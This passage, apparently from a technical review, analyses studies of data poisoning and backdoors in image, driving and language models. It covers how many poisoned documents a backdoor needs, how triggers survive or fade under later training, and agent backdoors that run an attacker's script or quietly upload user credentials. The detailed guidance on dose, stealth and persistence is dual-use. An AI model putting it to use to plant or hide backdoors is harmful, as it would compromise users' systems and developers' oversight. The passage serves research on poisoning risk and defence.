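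The measurements in the long-tailed study only weakly support this argument. Pang and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, so the largest class had 5,000 images and the smallest 100, and poisoned 10% of the whole training set. When the attacker's chosen label was a common class, an attack called IAB fooled the model on about 94% of triggered images from the most common third of classes and 92% from the rarest third. For another attack, WaNet, the rates were 93% and 96%. The gap was large in one setting, when training also corrected for class size. IAB then succeeded on 89% of triggered images from common classes and 64% from rare ones, while WaNet's rates were 94% and 90%.

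Random selection may explain why the gaps were usually small. It poisons about 10% of every class, whether that is 10 images out of 100 or 500 out of 5,000. The model may also learn the trigger from the common classes and apply it to the rare ones. These attackers poisoned 10% of the dataset, which is a very high dose, and they controlled the whole training process, unlike someone who only uploads data.

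### Aiming at a rare class

Pang and colleagues also varied the target class, meaning the class the model was supposed to assign to triggered images. IAB and WaNet put false labels on the poisoned images. The other two attacks in the table are clean-label, so they could only poison images already in the target class. For these two, Pang and colleagues poisoned half of that class, whatever its size.

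| Target class | IAB | WaNet | Label-consistent attack (clean-label) | SIG (clean-label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest third | 93% | 95% | 87% | 91% |
| Middle third | 92% | 96% | 95% | 85% |
| Rarest third | 94% | 97% | 34% | 41% |

The rarity of the target made little difference to the attacks with false labels, probably because the attacker could use as many images from other classes as the 10% dose allowed. Both clean-label attacks collapsed on rare targets although their local share was always 50%, which is 2,500 images in the largest class and 50 in the smallest. A high local share therefore isn't enough if the class has too few images to poison. The threshold depends on the attack, though. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, SIG with a stronger trigger and 80% of the target class poisoned fell only from 96% to 90%.

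In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test at lower doses on photographs of German traffic signs. Their attacker supplies the data for a single class and does not change the labels. They applied the SIG attack to four sign classes of different sizes, poisoning 10% of the class each time, and compared poisoning randomly chosen images with poisoning images chosen to make the attack stronger.

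| Images in target class | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Success, random images | Success, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 0.38% | 48% | 57% |
| 900 | 90 | 0.23% | 44% | 45% |
| 300 | 30 | 0.08% | 2% | 24% |
| 150 | 15 | 0.04% | 16% | 28% |

Success was much lower for the two small classes than for the two large ones, but it did not fall steadily with class size. With random images, 15 poisoned images among 150 succeeded more often than 30 among 300. There is only one class of each size, and signs differ in shape and colour, so some may be easier to confuse with others. Within the largest class, the number of poisoned images had surprisingly little effect, as 75, 150 and 300 random images all gave a success rate of 48–49%.

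A high local share also did not help much in their test on photographs of public figures. The target was a person with 322 training images. SIG succeeded 13% of the time with 20% of them poisoned, about 64 images, and 50% of the time with 5% of a CIFAR-10 class poisoned, or 250 images. The two datasets differ in many ways, but the larger count went with the higher success rate despite a local share four times smaller. Which images the attacker poisons can matter as much as how many. On CIFAR-10, a different attack with 25 poisoned images succeeded from 13% to 90% of the time, depending on which images it poisoned.

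### Which of these is a rare road scene?

Suppose an attacker wants a driving model not to slow down at level crossings. The level crossing is the rare concept, and the poisoned clips contradict the clean clips of cars stopping there. This attack most resembles Nightshade, and the natural measure of the dose is the local share, meaning the poisoned fraction of level-crossing clips. The poisoned clips would also have to compete with clean clips of related scenes, perhaps including cars stopping at red lights, just as clean pictures of puppies protect the concept of a dog.

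If the attacker wants the car to ignore only crossings with a certain sticker, the attack looks more like the one on MNIST. The source is rare, and the target behaviour, carrying on at normal speed, is one of the most common in any driving dataset. Lin and colleagues' result suggests that this combination favours the attacker, though traffic is very different from handwritten digits.

The experiments with rare target classes correspond to a different attack, such as making the car brake hard on an open road whenever it passes a particular billboard. The scene is ordinary but hard braking is rare, so an attacker limited to genuine recordings of it could run out of clips to alter, as the clean-label attacks ran out of images.

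Whether a larger dataset makes the first of these attacks harder depends on which scenes the fleet records. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Nightshade's 2% applied to driving. To attack the carmaker with 5,000 level-crossing clips among a million, the attacker would need about 100 poisoned clips. If the dataset grew to a hundred million clips with the same mix of scenes, the attacker would need about 10,000. If all the new clips came from motorways, 100 would still be enough.

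## Language-model pretraining: 250 documents at every size tested

If clean clips of level crossings protect a driving model from false ones, an attacker does better to choose a trigger that appears in no clean example. For a language model, the simplest choice is a made-up string of characters. Only the attacker's documents contain that string, so their local share is 100% however much text the developer collects. Souly and colleagues used such triggers to measure how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs as the training text grows.

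Souly and colleagues ran their largest experiments on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of text from the web. In the later stage, post-training, developers teach the model to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. The attack came from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind CorruptEncoder. Zhang and Rando's group assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text. They thought this attainable because an attacker could reach an estimated 0.27% of one open training corpus through Wikipedia alone. But 0.1% is 12 million tokens for a model trained on 12 billion, and 260 million for a model trained on 260 billion. Souly and colleagues tested whether attacking the larger model requires the extra 248 million tokens.

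### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, following a common rule (known as "Chinchilla-optimal") for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

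The table gives the eight training sets, with the poisoning rate in tokens and the average spacing that 250 documents produce.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Rate with 250 documents | Tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% | 24 million |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% | 96 million |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% | 80 million |
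| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% | 320 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

The backdoor is a denial-of-service attack, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it at any point in pretraining, whereas many other backdoors appear only once a model has learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming next. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is noticeably degraded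 at that point.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every size. The backdoor also appeared at about the same percentage of the way through training in each model. The models agreed more closely with 500 documents than with 250, and with 500 the ranges across seeds overlapped for all the models throughout training.

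This result is surprising given the spacing in the last column. In the largest run, the model trained on about a billion tokens of ordinary text between poisoned documents, 43 times as many as in the smallest run. If ordinary text steadily erased what the model had learned from the poisoned documents, the backdoor should have been much weaker in the largest run.

### How much growth the results allow

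Souly and colleagues tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so we know only that the threshold lay between 100 and 250 in every configuration. It could have risen up to 2.5-fold while the training text grew 43-fold. This rules out a threshold that grows in proportion to N, and also one that grows as √N, which would have risen 6.6-fold. If the threshold follows a power law, k ∝ N^a, then a must be below about 0.24. The results are consistent with a constant threshold, but also with one that grows as log log N.

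This calculation compares models of different sizes, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that extra clean text may weaken the poison while extra parameters make up for it. The runs on half and double the data avoid this problem, but they cover only a fourfold range. If the number of poisoned documents needed were proportional to the amount of training data, it would rise fourfold over that range, and the results rule this out for both of the smaller models. If it grew with the square root of the data, it would only double, say from 110 documents to 220, and that increase would be missed with only three widely spaced counts. The learning curves are similar, which makes a doubling less likely but doesn't rule it out.

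The distinction hardly matters to language-model developers, who usually enlarge the model and the dataset together. It would matter more to a carmaker whose model has to run on the computer already installed in the car, because its dataset would grow while the model stayed the same size. For a fixed model size, these runs cover a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

Gibberish is also an unusual thing to teach. The model has only to abandon its normal predictions, and almost any nonsense counts as success.

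### A model that switches to German

To test a more specific behaviour, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. Pretraining many models from scratch again would have cost too much, so they used Pythia, a family of open models with published training data, code and intermediate versions. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, with poisoned examples mixed in. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens.

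The researchers varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The paper gives the length of these runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had backdoors of about the same strength, regardless of how much clean text they had also been trained on.

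The model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate when a large part of each poisoned batch was poisoned. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that success depends on the number of successive training steps that include some poison. Each training step adjusts the model once, using the average error over the whole batch, so 512 poisoned sequences influence more adjustments when they are spread over many batches than when they share one. The researchers expect the effect to be irrelevant to real attacks on pretraining, where a batch would rarely contain more than one poisoned document.

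Another experiment used batches made entirely of poisoned examples. The researchers started from three versions of Pythia, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, or between about 73 billion and 298 billion tokens of clean text. They trained each version on ten poisoned batches at the same low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches. With each version's original learning rate, it took roughly the same number of batches, though the results for the earliest version were noisier.

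The formula that they fitted to the Pythia results has no term for the amount of clean data:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^k).

The paper describes k as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula seems to match the experiment only if k is the number of fully poisoned batches. The formula then gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, many more than the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish. The comparison is loose because the behaviours differ, but it shows how much the number of poisoned examples needed can depend on how they are grouped during training.

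This experiment varied only the amount of clean text that came before the poison. It shows that training on more clean text first does not make a model harder to poison, at least over this fourfold range. It did not test the effect of clean text that comes after the poison.

### What later clean training removes

The German backdoor weakened when training continued on clean text alone. Souly and colleagues trained three models, each with a different mixture of density and frequency, until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then continued for at least 1,700 steps without poison. The success rate declined slowly in all three, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three cases, the researchers do not say which mixtures last longest.

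In a separate run, Souly and colleagues trained the version of Pythia saved after 142,000 batches on five fully poisoned batches, then finished its original training schedule on clean text. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. The decline is steep at first and then very gradual. This would help to explain why a billion tokens between poisoned documents weakened the backdoor so little, though they measured the decay for the German backdoor in Pythia and not for the gibberish one.

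Clean training also helped the attacker in one respect. Immediately after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger, which might have alerted a tester. A short period of clean training almost entirely stopped this. After 995 clean steps, the poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the original on seven standard benchmarks.

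Post-training is a harsher test of a backdoor than further training on web text, because it teaches the model how to behave. Souly and colleagues imitated it for Pythia with 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. Only 250 training steps on these examples brought the attack success rate to nearly zero, whether or not the researchers had first taught the model to follow instructions. The examples trained the model directly against the backdoor's behaviour, much as safety training discourages compliance with harmful requests. The researchers say they haven't demonstrated a pretraining attack that survives realistic post-training. They also say they tested a narrow subset of behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned data.

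Zhang and colleagues had looked more closely at whether poisoning survives post-training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the corpus behind OLMo, an open language model. Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on good example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. They tested four attacks separately, each poisoning 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens.

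- In the denial-of-service attack, the poisoned models still answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish. Without the trigger they were indistinguishable from clean models.
- A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain private instructions. It leaked more text than a handwritten extraction request did in all but the smallest model.
- A third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and it did not survive. The trigger often reduced the answers to incoherent text, but a safety classifier found no consistent increase in unsafe ones.
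- The fourth attack, which uses no trigger, changed the model's opinions and factual beliefs, and it survived.

The failure of the third contrasts with a 2024 result by Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors survived safety training. However, they had planted theirs by fine-tuning a model that was already trained. Post-training worked most directly against the harmful-request and German backdoors, which may be why both disappeared, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated pattern.

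To find the lowest effective poisoning rate, they repeated the denial-of-service attack at lower rates, pretraining all five models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each time. The results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%. The attack was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens, but did not clearly work at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, the lowest rate they tried. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, the attack failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (about 420,000 tokens).

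The two ranges overlap, which is reassuring given that one team measured the effect before post-training and the other after it. They would probably disagree if counted in documents, because Zhang and colleagues used short simulated chats and would have needed thousands of them to reach a million tokens. For this attack, the amount of poisoned text may be a better guide than the number of documents.

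### An agent that runs the attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later tested a behaviour with more serious consequences, in agents that carry out a user's request by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script controlled by the attacker. Only the pretraining text contained poison. Post-training used clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

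The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The experiments compared two triggers: a rare string, which the attacker would have to get into the agent's input, and an ordinary string that could occur in the victim's own requests. The poisoned documents were written in two ways, and the table gives results for the more effective one, averaged over three seeds, after all post-training.

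| Model | Ordinary trigger, any hit in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any hit in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the headline figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issues the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by noting that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But it makes weak backdoors look considerably stronger. An agent with a 1% chance of issuing the command on each independent try has about a 28% chance of issuing it at least once in 32. On a single try, the largest model issued the command about half the time with the ordinary trigger and under 2% of the time with the rare one.

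Post-training barely changed the strongest of these backdoors. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, success over 32 tries was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Models pretrained without poison never issued the command. The poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tasks. The strength of the backdoors varied widely between seeds. For the middle model, the three runs averaged 51.9% but ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

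All three models were trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so neither the poison count nor the poisoning rate can explain the rise from 13.1% to 92.7%. The probable cause is model size. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training, and they expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating from three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which also fixed the training text at 100 billion tokens, only the prompt-repeating attack clearly grew stronger with model size.

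Like any experiment at a single dataset size, the main one can't test whether the required count stays constant as the clean text grows.

### Fewer documents, and different amounts of text

Some smaller experiments in the same paper come closer to such a test. Hu and colleagues reduced the dose for the largest model. In additional runs, they gave the two smaller models less text, 15 billion and 40 billion tokens, to suit their size. Their computing budget allowed only one seed per setting. The token figures below assume that poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, which is estimated from the counts and rates in the paper. All of these runs used the rare trigger, and the last column again counts any hit in 32 tries after all the post-training.

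| Model | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.025% | 20.8% |
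| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor still exists at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, in a model that never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But its 1.4% success rate over 32 tries is 0.07% on a single try, or about 22 hits in 32,000. Some of their other poisoned models, trained at 0.1%, issued the command nearly as often without the trigger (up to 0.06% of tries). The success rate was also lower with twenty times as much poison (0.8% at 0.01%, against 1.4% at 0.0005%), which the researchers attribute to noise between seeds. So the evidence that the attack survives at 0.0005% is a few hits in one model.

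Across the three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, the training text grows from 15 billion to 100 billion tokens, and the success rate goes from 0.6% to 20.8% and then to 0.8%. No rule based on the count or rate of poisoned documents predicts that pattern, and the models also differ in size. The 20.8% is probably due to a lucky seed. When the same model was trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned tokens, its success rate across three seeds ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. These runs neither support nor contradict the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed for this behaviour stays constant.

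Some backdoors need more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues tried that number in five runs, and the backdoor failed in all of them, including one with the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger, which had been so effective at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Part of the reason is that their documents were short, with about 50,000 tokens in all 250, against 420,000 in the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues. But 2,500 documents, with about 500,000 tokens, also had almost no effect. Issuing one exact command, in a conversation format that first appears in post-training, is evidently much harder to teach than gibberish. If a fixed number of documents is enough at every model size, that number would have to depend on the behaviour.

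Hu and colleagues also note that some developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that upweights high-quality text. They say nobody knows whether poison would persist differently through this stage.

### False statements without a trigger

All the backdoors above rely on a string or situation that clean text rarely or never associates with a competing response, so the attacker can associate it with a chosen one. The fourth attack by Zhang and colleagues did not have this advantage. They wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer, and filled the poisoned documents with conversations in which the assistant always gave the answer they had chosen. They chose the wrong answer for every factual comparison and picked at random for the product comparisons, where there may be no right answer.

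For each comparison they wrote 50 differently worded questions, 40 for the poisoned documents and 10 for testing. They measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring their choice than to one favouring the alternative. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the false fact or the chosen product more often than clean models did. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that it is slightly smaller, although Texas is more than 50% larger.

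This attack can affect anyone who asks about the subject, with no special input. But it used a large dose of 100 million poisoned tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons if the tokens were divided equally. That is probably far more text than the clean corpus devotes to the relative size of Texas and California, so the false statements may well have outnumbered the true ones. Zhang and colleagues tested only one rate and one amount of text for this attack, so their results can't show what would happen if the true statements were in the majority.

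For example, suppose one clean document in 100,000 answers some medical question correctly, and an attacker adds 250 documents with a false answer. A corpus of ten million documents has 100 correct ones, so the attacker's local share is 71%. A corpus of a billion has 10,000 correct ones, so the share is 2.4%. For a backdoor, the attacker's local share is 100% in both. If the model's answer depends on the balance of statements about the question, an attacker must add false documents in proportion to the size of the corpus to change it, just as Nightshade's attackers had to add more poisoned images when there were more clean images of the same concept.

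## Language-model fine-tuning: count and share varied separately

For a single job, robot makers usually fine-tune a pretrained vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, on a much smaller set of recorded demonstrations. Fine-tuning experiments are therefore more relevant to robots than the pretraining runs in which 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size tested. Fine-tuning also takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the poison count and the amount of clean data separately and repeat each combination with several random seeds.

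Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. There is less research on how practical this route is than on how practical it is to poison web pages.

### A few dozen examples among 1,000 or 100,000

In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, the amount of clean text varied only fourfold for any one model size. Their fine-tuning runs varied the dataset size a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and all used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with a harmful request when the trigger came after it.

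Each dataset contained harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful question containing the trigger with a harmful answer. The model trained on the data once, in batches of 32. The researchers repeated each setting five times and reported the median.

The attack success rate depended mainly on the poison count, and the amount of clean data made very little difference. The researchers plot the results without listing thresholds, but the formula they fitted to the runs gives an estimate:

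attack success rate = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^k).

Under this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the poisoning rate falls from 3% to 0.034%. An average batch contained about one poisoned example in the smallest dataset, while only about one batch in 90 contained any in the largest.

These thresholds are rough. The formula's output cannot exceed 86%, but one model trained on 100 poisoned examples in 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The same model refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of harmful requests containing a similar string.

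Souly and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They used the German-answer backdoor from their Pythia experiments, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Most settings at the largest size had only one run, because of the cost. The formula fitted to these runs predicts that 32 to 37 poisoned examples are enough to reach 80%, well below the observed range, so the estimate for Llama could be off by a similar margin. The harmful-request backdoor took more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5-Turbo than in Llama. The researchers could not tell why, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its service.

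In the pretraining experiments, model size grew with the amount of clean text, so the extra parameters might have offset the extra text. A 2024 study by Bowen and others, which Souly and colleagues cite, gave this concern some support by concluding that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. The fine-tuning runs avoided this problem by keeping the model the same while the data grew, and the threshold still barely moved.

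However, the Llama experiments did not vary the ratio of poisoned examples to refused harmful questions. Every run included equal numbers of the two, so half of the harmful questions were always poisoned, and only the harmless instructions grew a hundredfold. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a change in this ratio in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests, nearly all of which received refusals. Poisoning 2% of the harmful requests, or 90 examples, gave a success rate above 90%, although the refusals outnumbered the poisoned examples 49 to one. The refusals probably offered little protection because none of them contained the trigger.

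### Learning rate and order

Other training choices mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,000 examples, varying the learning rate over a sixteenfold range. Pushing the attack's success rate past 80% took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. Llama showed the same pattern when fine-tuned on 10,000 examples.

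The order of the data also mattered. When the poisoned examples came after all the harmless instructions, 100 of them worked but 20 did not. Fewer were needed at the end of a dataset of 1,000 than at the end of one of 10,000, so the earlier clean data protected the model somewhat in this arrangement. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suspect that harmless fine-tuning shifts the model to a state from which the backdoor is harder to learn. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poisoned examples at the end had much less effect because the model was hardly changing by then.

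The paper is inconsistent about poisoned examples placed at the start of training. The text reports that 20 were enough for the backdoor to work, while a figure caption describes this placement as mostly ineffective. Both statements are compatible with the finding that the backdoor faded as clean training continued. After 100,000 further clean examples, the success rate was close to zero however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

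This is consistent with the main finding, in which a few dozen poisoned examples worked in a dataset of 100,000, because those examples were shuffled into the clean data. If 34 poisoned examples fall at random positions among 100,000, an average of only about 2,900 examples follow the last one. The clean data are spread between the poisoned examples, so the model trains on another one before it has forgotten the poison. These experiments therefore show a constant count only for shuffled data, not for a poisoned batch that a developer uses early and never again.

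### A hidden command that took about a thousand examples

Dozens of examples were enough to teach a model to speak German or drop its refusals, but teaching it a precise action took many more. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that run commands, like those of Hu and colleagues. Once the date shown to the agent reached a chosen year, the backdoor made it add a command that uploaded the user's credentials. The agent's reply mentioned only the legitimate work.

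The attacker in this scenario publishes the finished model and controls all of its training, so they can use thousands of poisoned examples without extra effort. After training on 3,181 poisoned and 3,181 clean conversations, the 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 issued the malicious command on 99.6% of requests containing the trigger and 0.3% of those without it.

Pallakonda and colleagues trained that model 161 times to find how few poisoned examples could install the backdoor. They varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181, with four seeds per combination near the boundary between success and failure. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when they made up almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000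 poisoned examples. Models below the boundary may still have partly learned the backdoor, since one that issued the command on half of triggered requests would count as a failure.

The researchers argue that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data does not, partly because success did not rise steadily with the share. When 25–35% of the data were poisoned, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, compared with 6 of 17 at 35–45%. That dip is small enough to be chance, and across the whole range success rose from none of 18 runs below 15% to all four above 65%. The better evidence is that no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. If the model needed a fixed share, runs with the least clean data should have succeeded with a few hundred, because two runs succeeded with less than a quarter of their data poisoned, which at these dataset sizes means about 1,060 poisoned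 examples at most.

However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The sweep rules out a threshold that grows in proportion to the clean data over that range, but a slow rise could easily go undetected. It doesn't show that 1,000 poisoned examples would still be enough among 100,000 clean ones.

Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical. A developer could not have told from the loss whether the attack had worked, and an attacker could not have counted on success.

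The amount of clean data did determine whether an installed backdoor stayed hidden. For each amount, the table shows how many backdoors were installed and how many of those fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests.

| Clean examples | Installed backdoors | Fired on 2% or less of ordinary requests | Median firing rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
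| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Installed backdoors usually stayed inactive on ordinary requests up to roughly the point where poisoned and clean examples were equal in number. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors stayed inactive on ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. A model that uploads credentials at nearly every request is easy to catch, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden depends on the developer's clean data. With 795 clean examples, the amount of poison needed to install the backdoor was almost always enough to make it easy to detect.

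### Clean data that strengthened the poison

In one set of experiments, clean data made the difference between no backdoor and a strong one. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B, a larger model of the same family, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. Although the lists contained no German, training a copy of the model on such lists can still make it answer in German, an effect known as subliminal learning.

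A copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned examples never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 with 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it contained another name or none.

Adding clean data also lengthens training, and the extra steps alone might have made the poison work. Clarke and colleagues tested this by training on only the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as the full mixture took, and the rate stayed at zero. Even 100,000 different poisoned examples, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

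The effect also occurs beyond number lists. In a second experiment, the poisoned examples used outdated nineteenth-century bird names, which can make a model adopt the outlook of that period. In a third, the researchers trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label 7, to test whether the patch would also make it misread digits they had never poisoned.

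| Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Rate with poison alone | Clean examples added | Rate after adding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German (Qwen3-8B) | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72% |
| Nineteenth-century persona (Qwen3-8B) | 600 | 8% | 20,000 | 72% |
| Reads other patched digits as 7 | 500 | 10% | 9,000 | 61% |

The persona figures are probably too high. A language model scored the answers, and when a person checked 220 that it had marked as nineteenth-century, only about 56% showed a coherent persona. The digit classifier is the best controlled of the three tests, because every run took the same number of steps. Adding the same number of correctly labelled digits from the classes 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate to 6%, so the gain came from clean versions of the poisoned digits.

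For the poisoning to work, the clean data had to resemble the poison without sharing its trigger. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the German rate to zero. Replacing half of the lists lowered it from 34% to 28% or 10%, depending on the source of the answers. Removing the name from every example also reduced the rate to zero.

Clarke and colleagues also found a minimum count. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave a German rate of 18% at the end of training, 650 gave 33% and 1,500 gave 70%. The minimum seems to depend on the batch size. With 500 poisoned examples, the rate was zero in all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64, but reached 24% in two of the three runs with batches of 256.

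Extra clean data weakened the attack when the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum needed. With 500 poisoned examples, the best rates were between 10% and 24% when the dataset had 25,000 or 50,000 clean examples, and between 0% and 6% when it had 100,000 or 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the best rates stayed between 42% and 62% for datasets of up to 400,000 clean examples. The results come from only two runs per setting, but they resemble those of Carlini and Terzis, whose attack weakened in larger datasets with 75 poisoned image-caption pairs but not with 300.

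Ten passes over a set of poisoned examples worked nearly as well as one pass over ten times as many, at least in this setting. Ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples gave German rates of 72% and 77% in two sets of runs, while one pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples gave 84%. In both cases, the model sees poisoned examples 50,000 times in about 8,200 steps.

### Why contrast helps a model find the trigger

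Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. The model predicts how strongly an answer should show the trait, such as German, by giving a weight to each of two features of the prompt, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example contains both features, so any two weights that add up to one fit the poisoned data perfectly, and the feature that matters can't be identified from those data.

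Among solutions that fit the data equally well, training favors smaller changes to the original model. Ridge regression represents this preference as a penalty on each weight. The researchers assume that the penalty on the task weight, a, is much smaller than the penalty on the trigger weight, c, because the task fills most of the prompt and the trigger is a single name. When all the training examples are poisoned, the solution with the lowest total penalty puts nearly all the weight on the task. Ordinary questions contain no number lists, so the model answers them in English even when the name appears.

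Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they count against the task weight. With k poisoned and m clean examples, fitting the model means minimising

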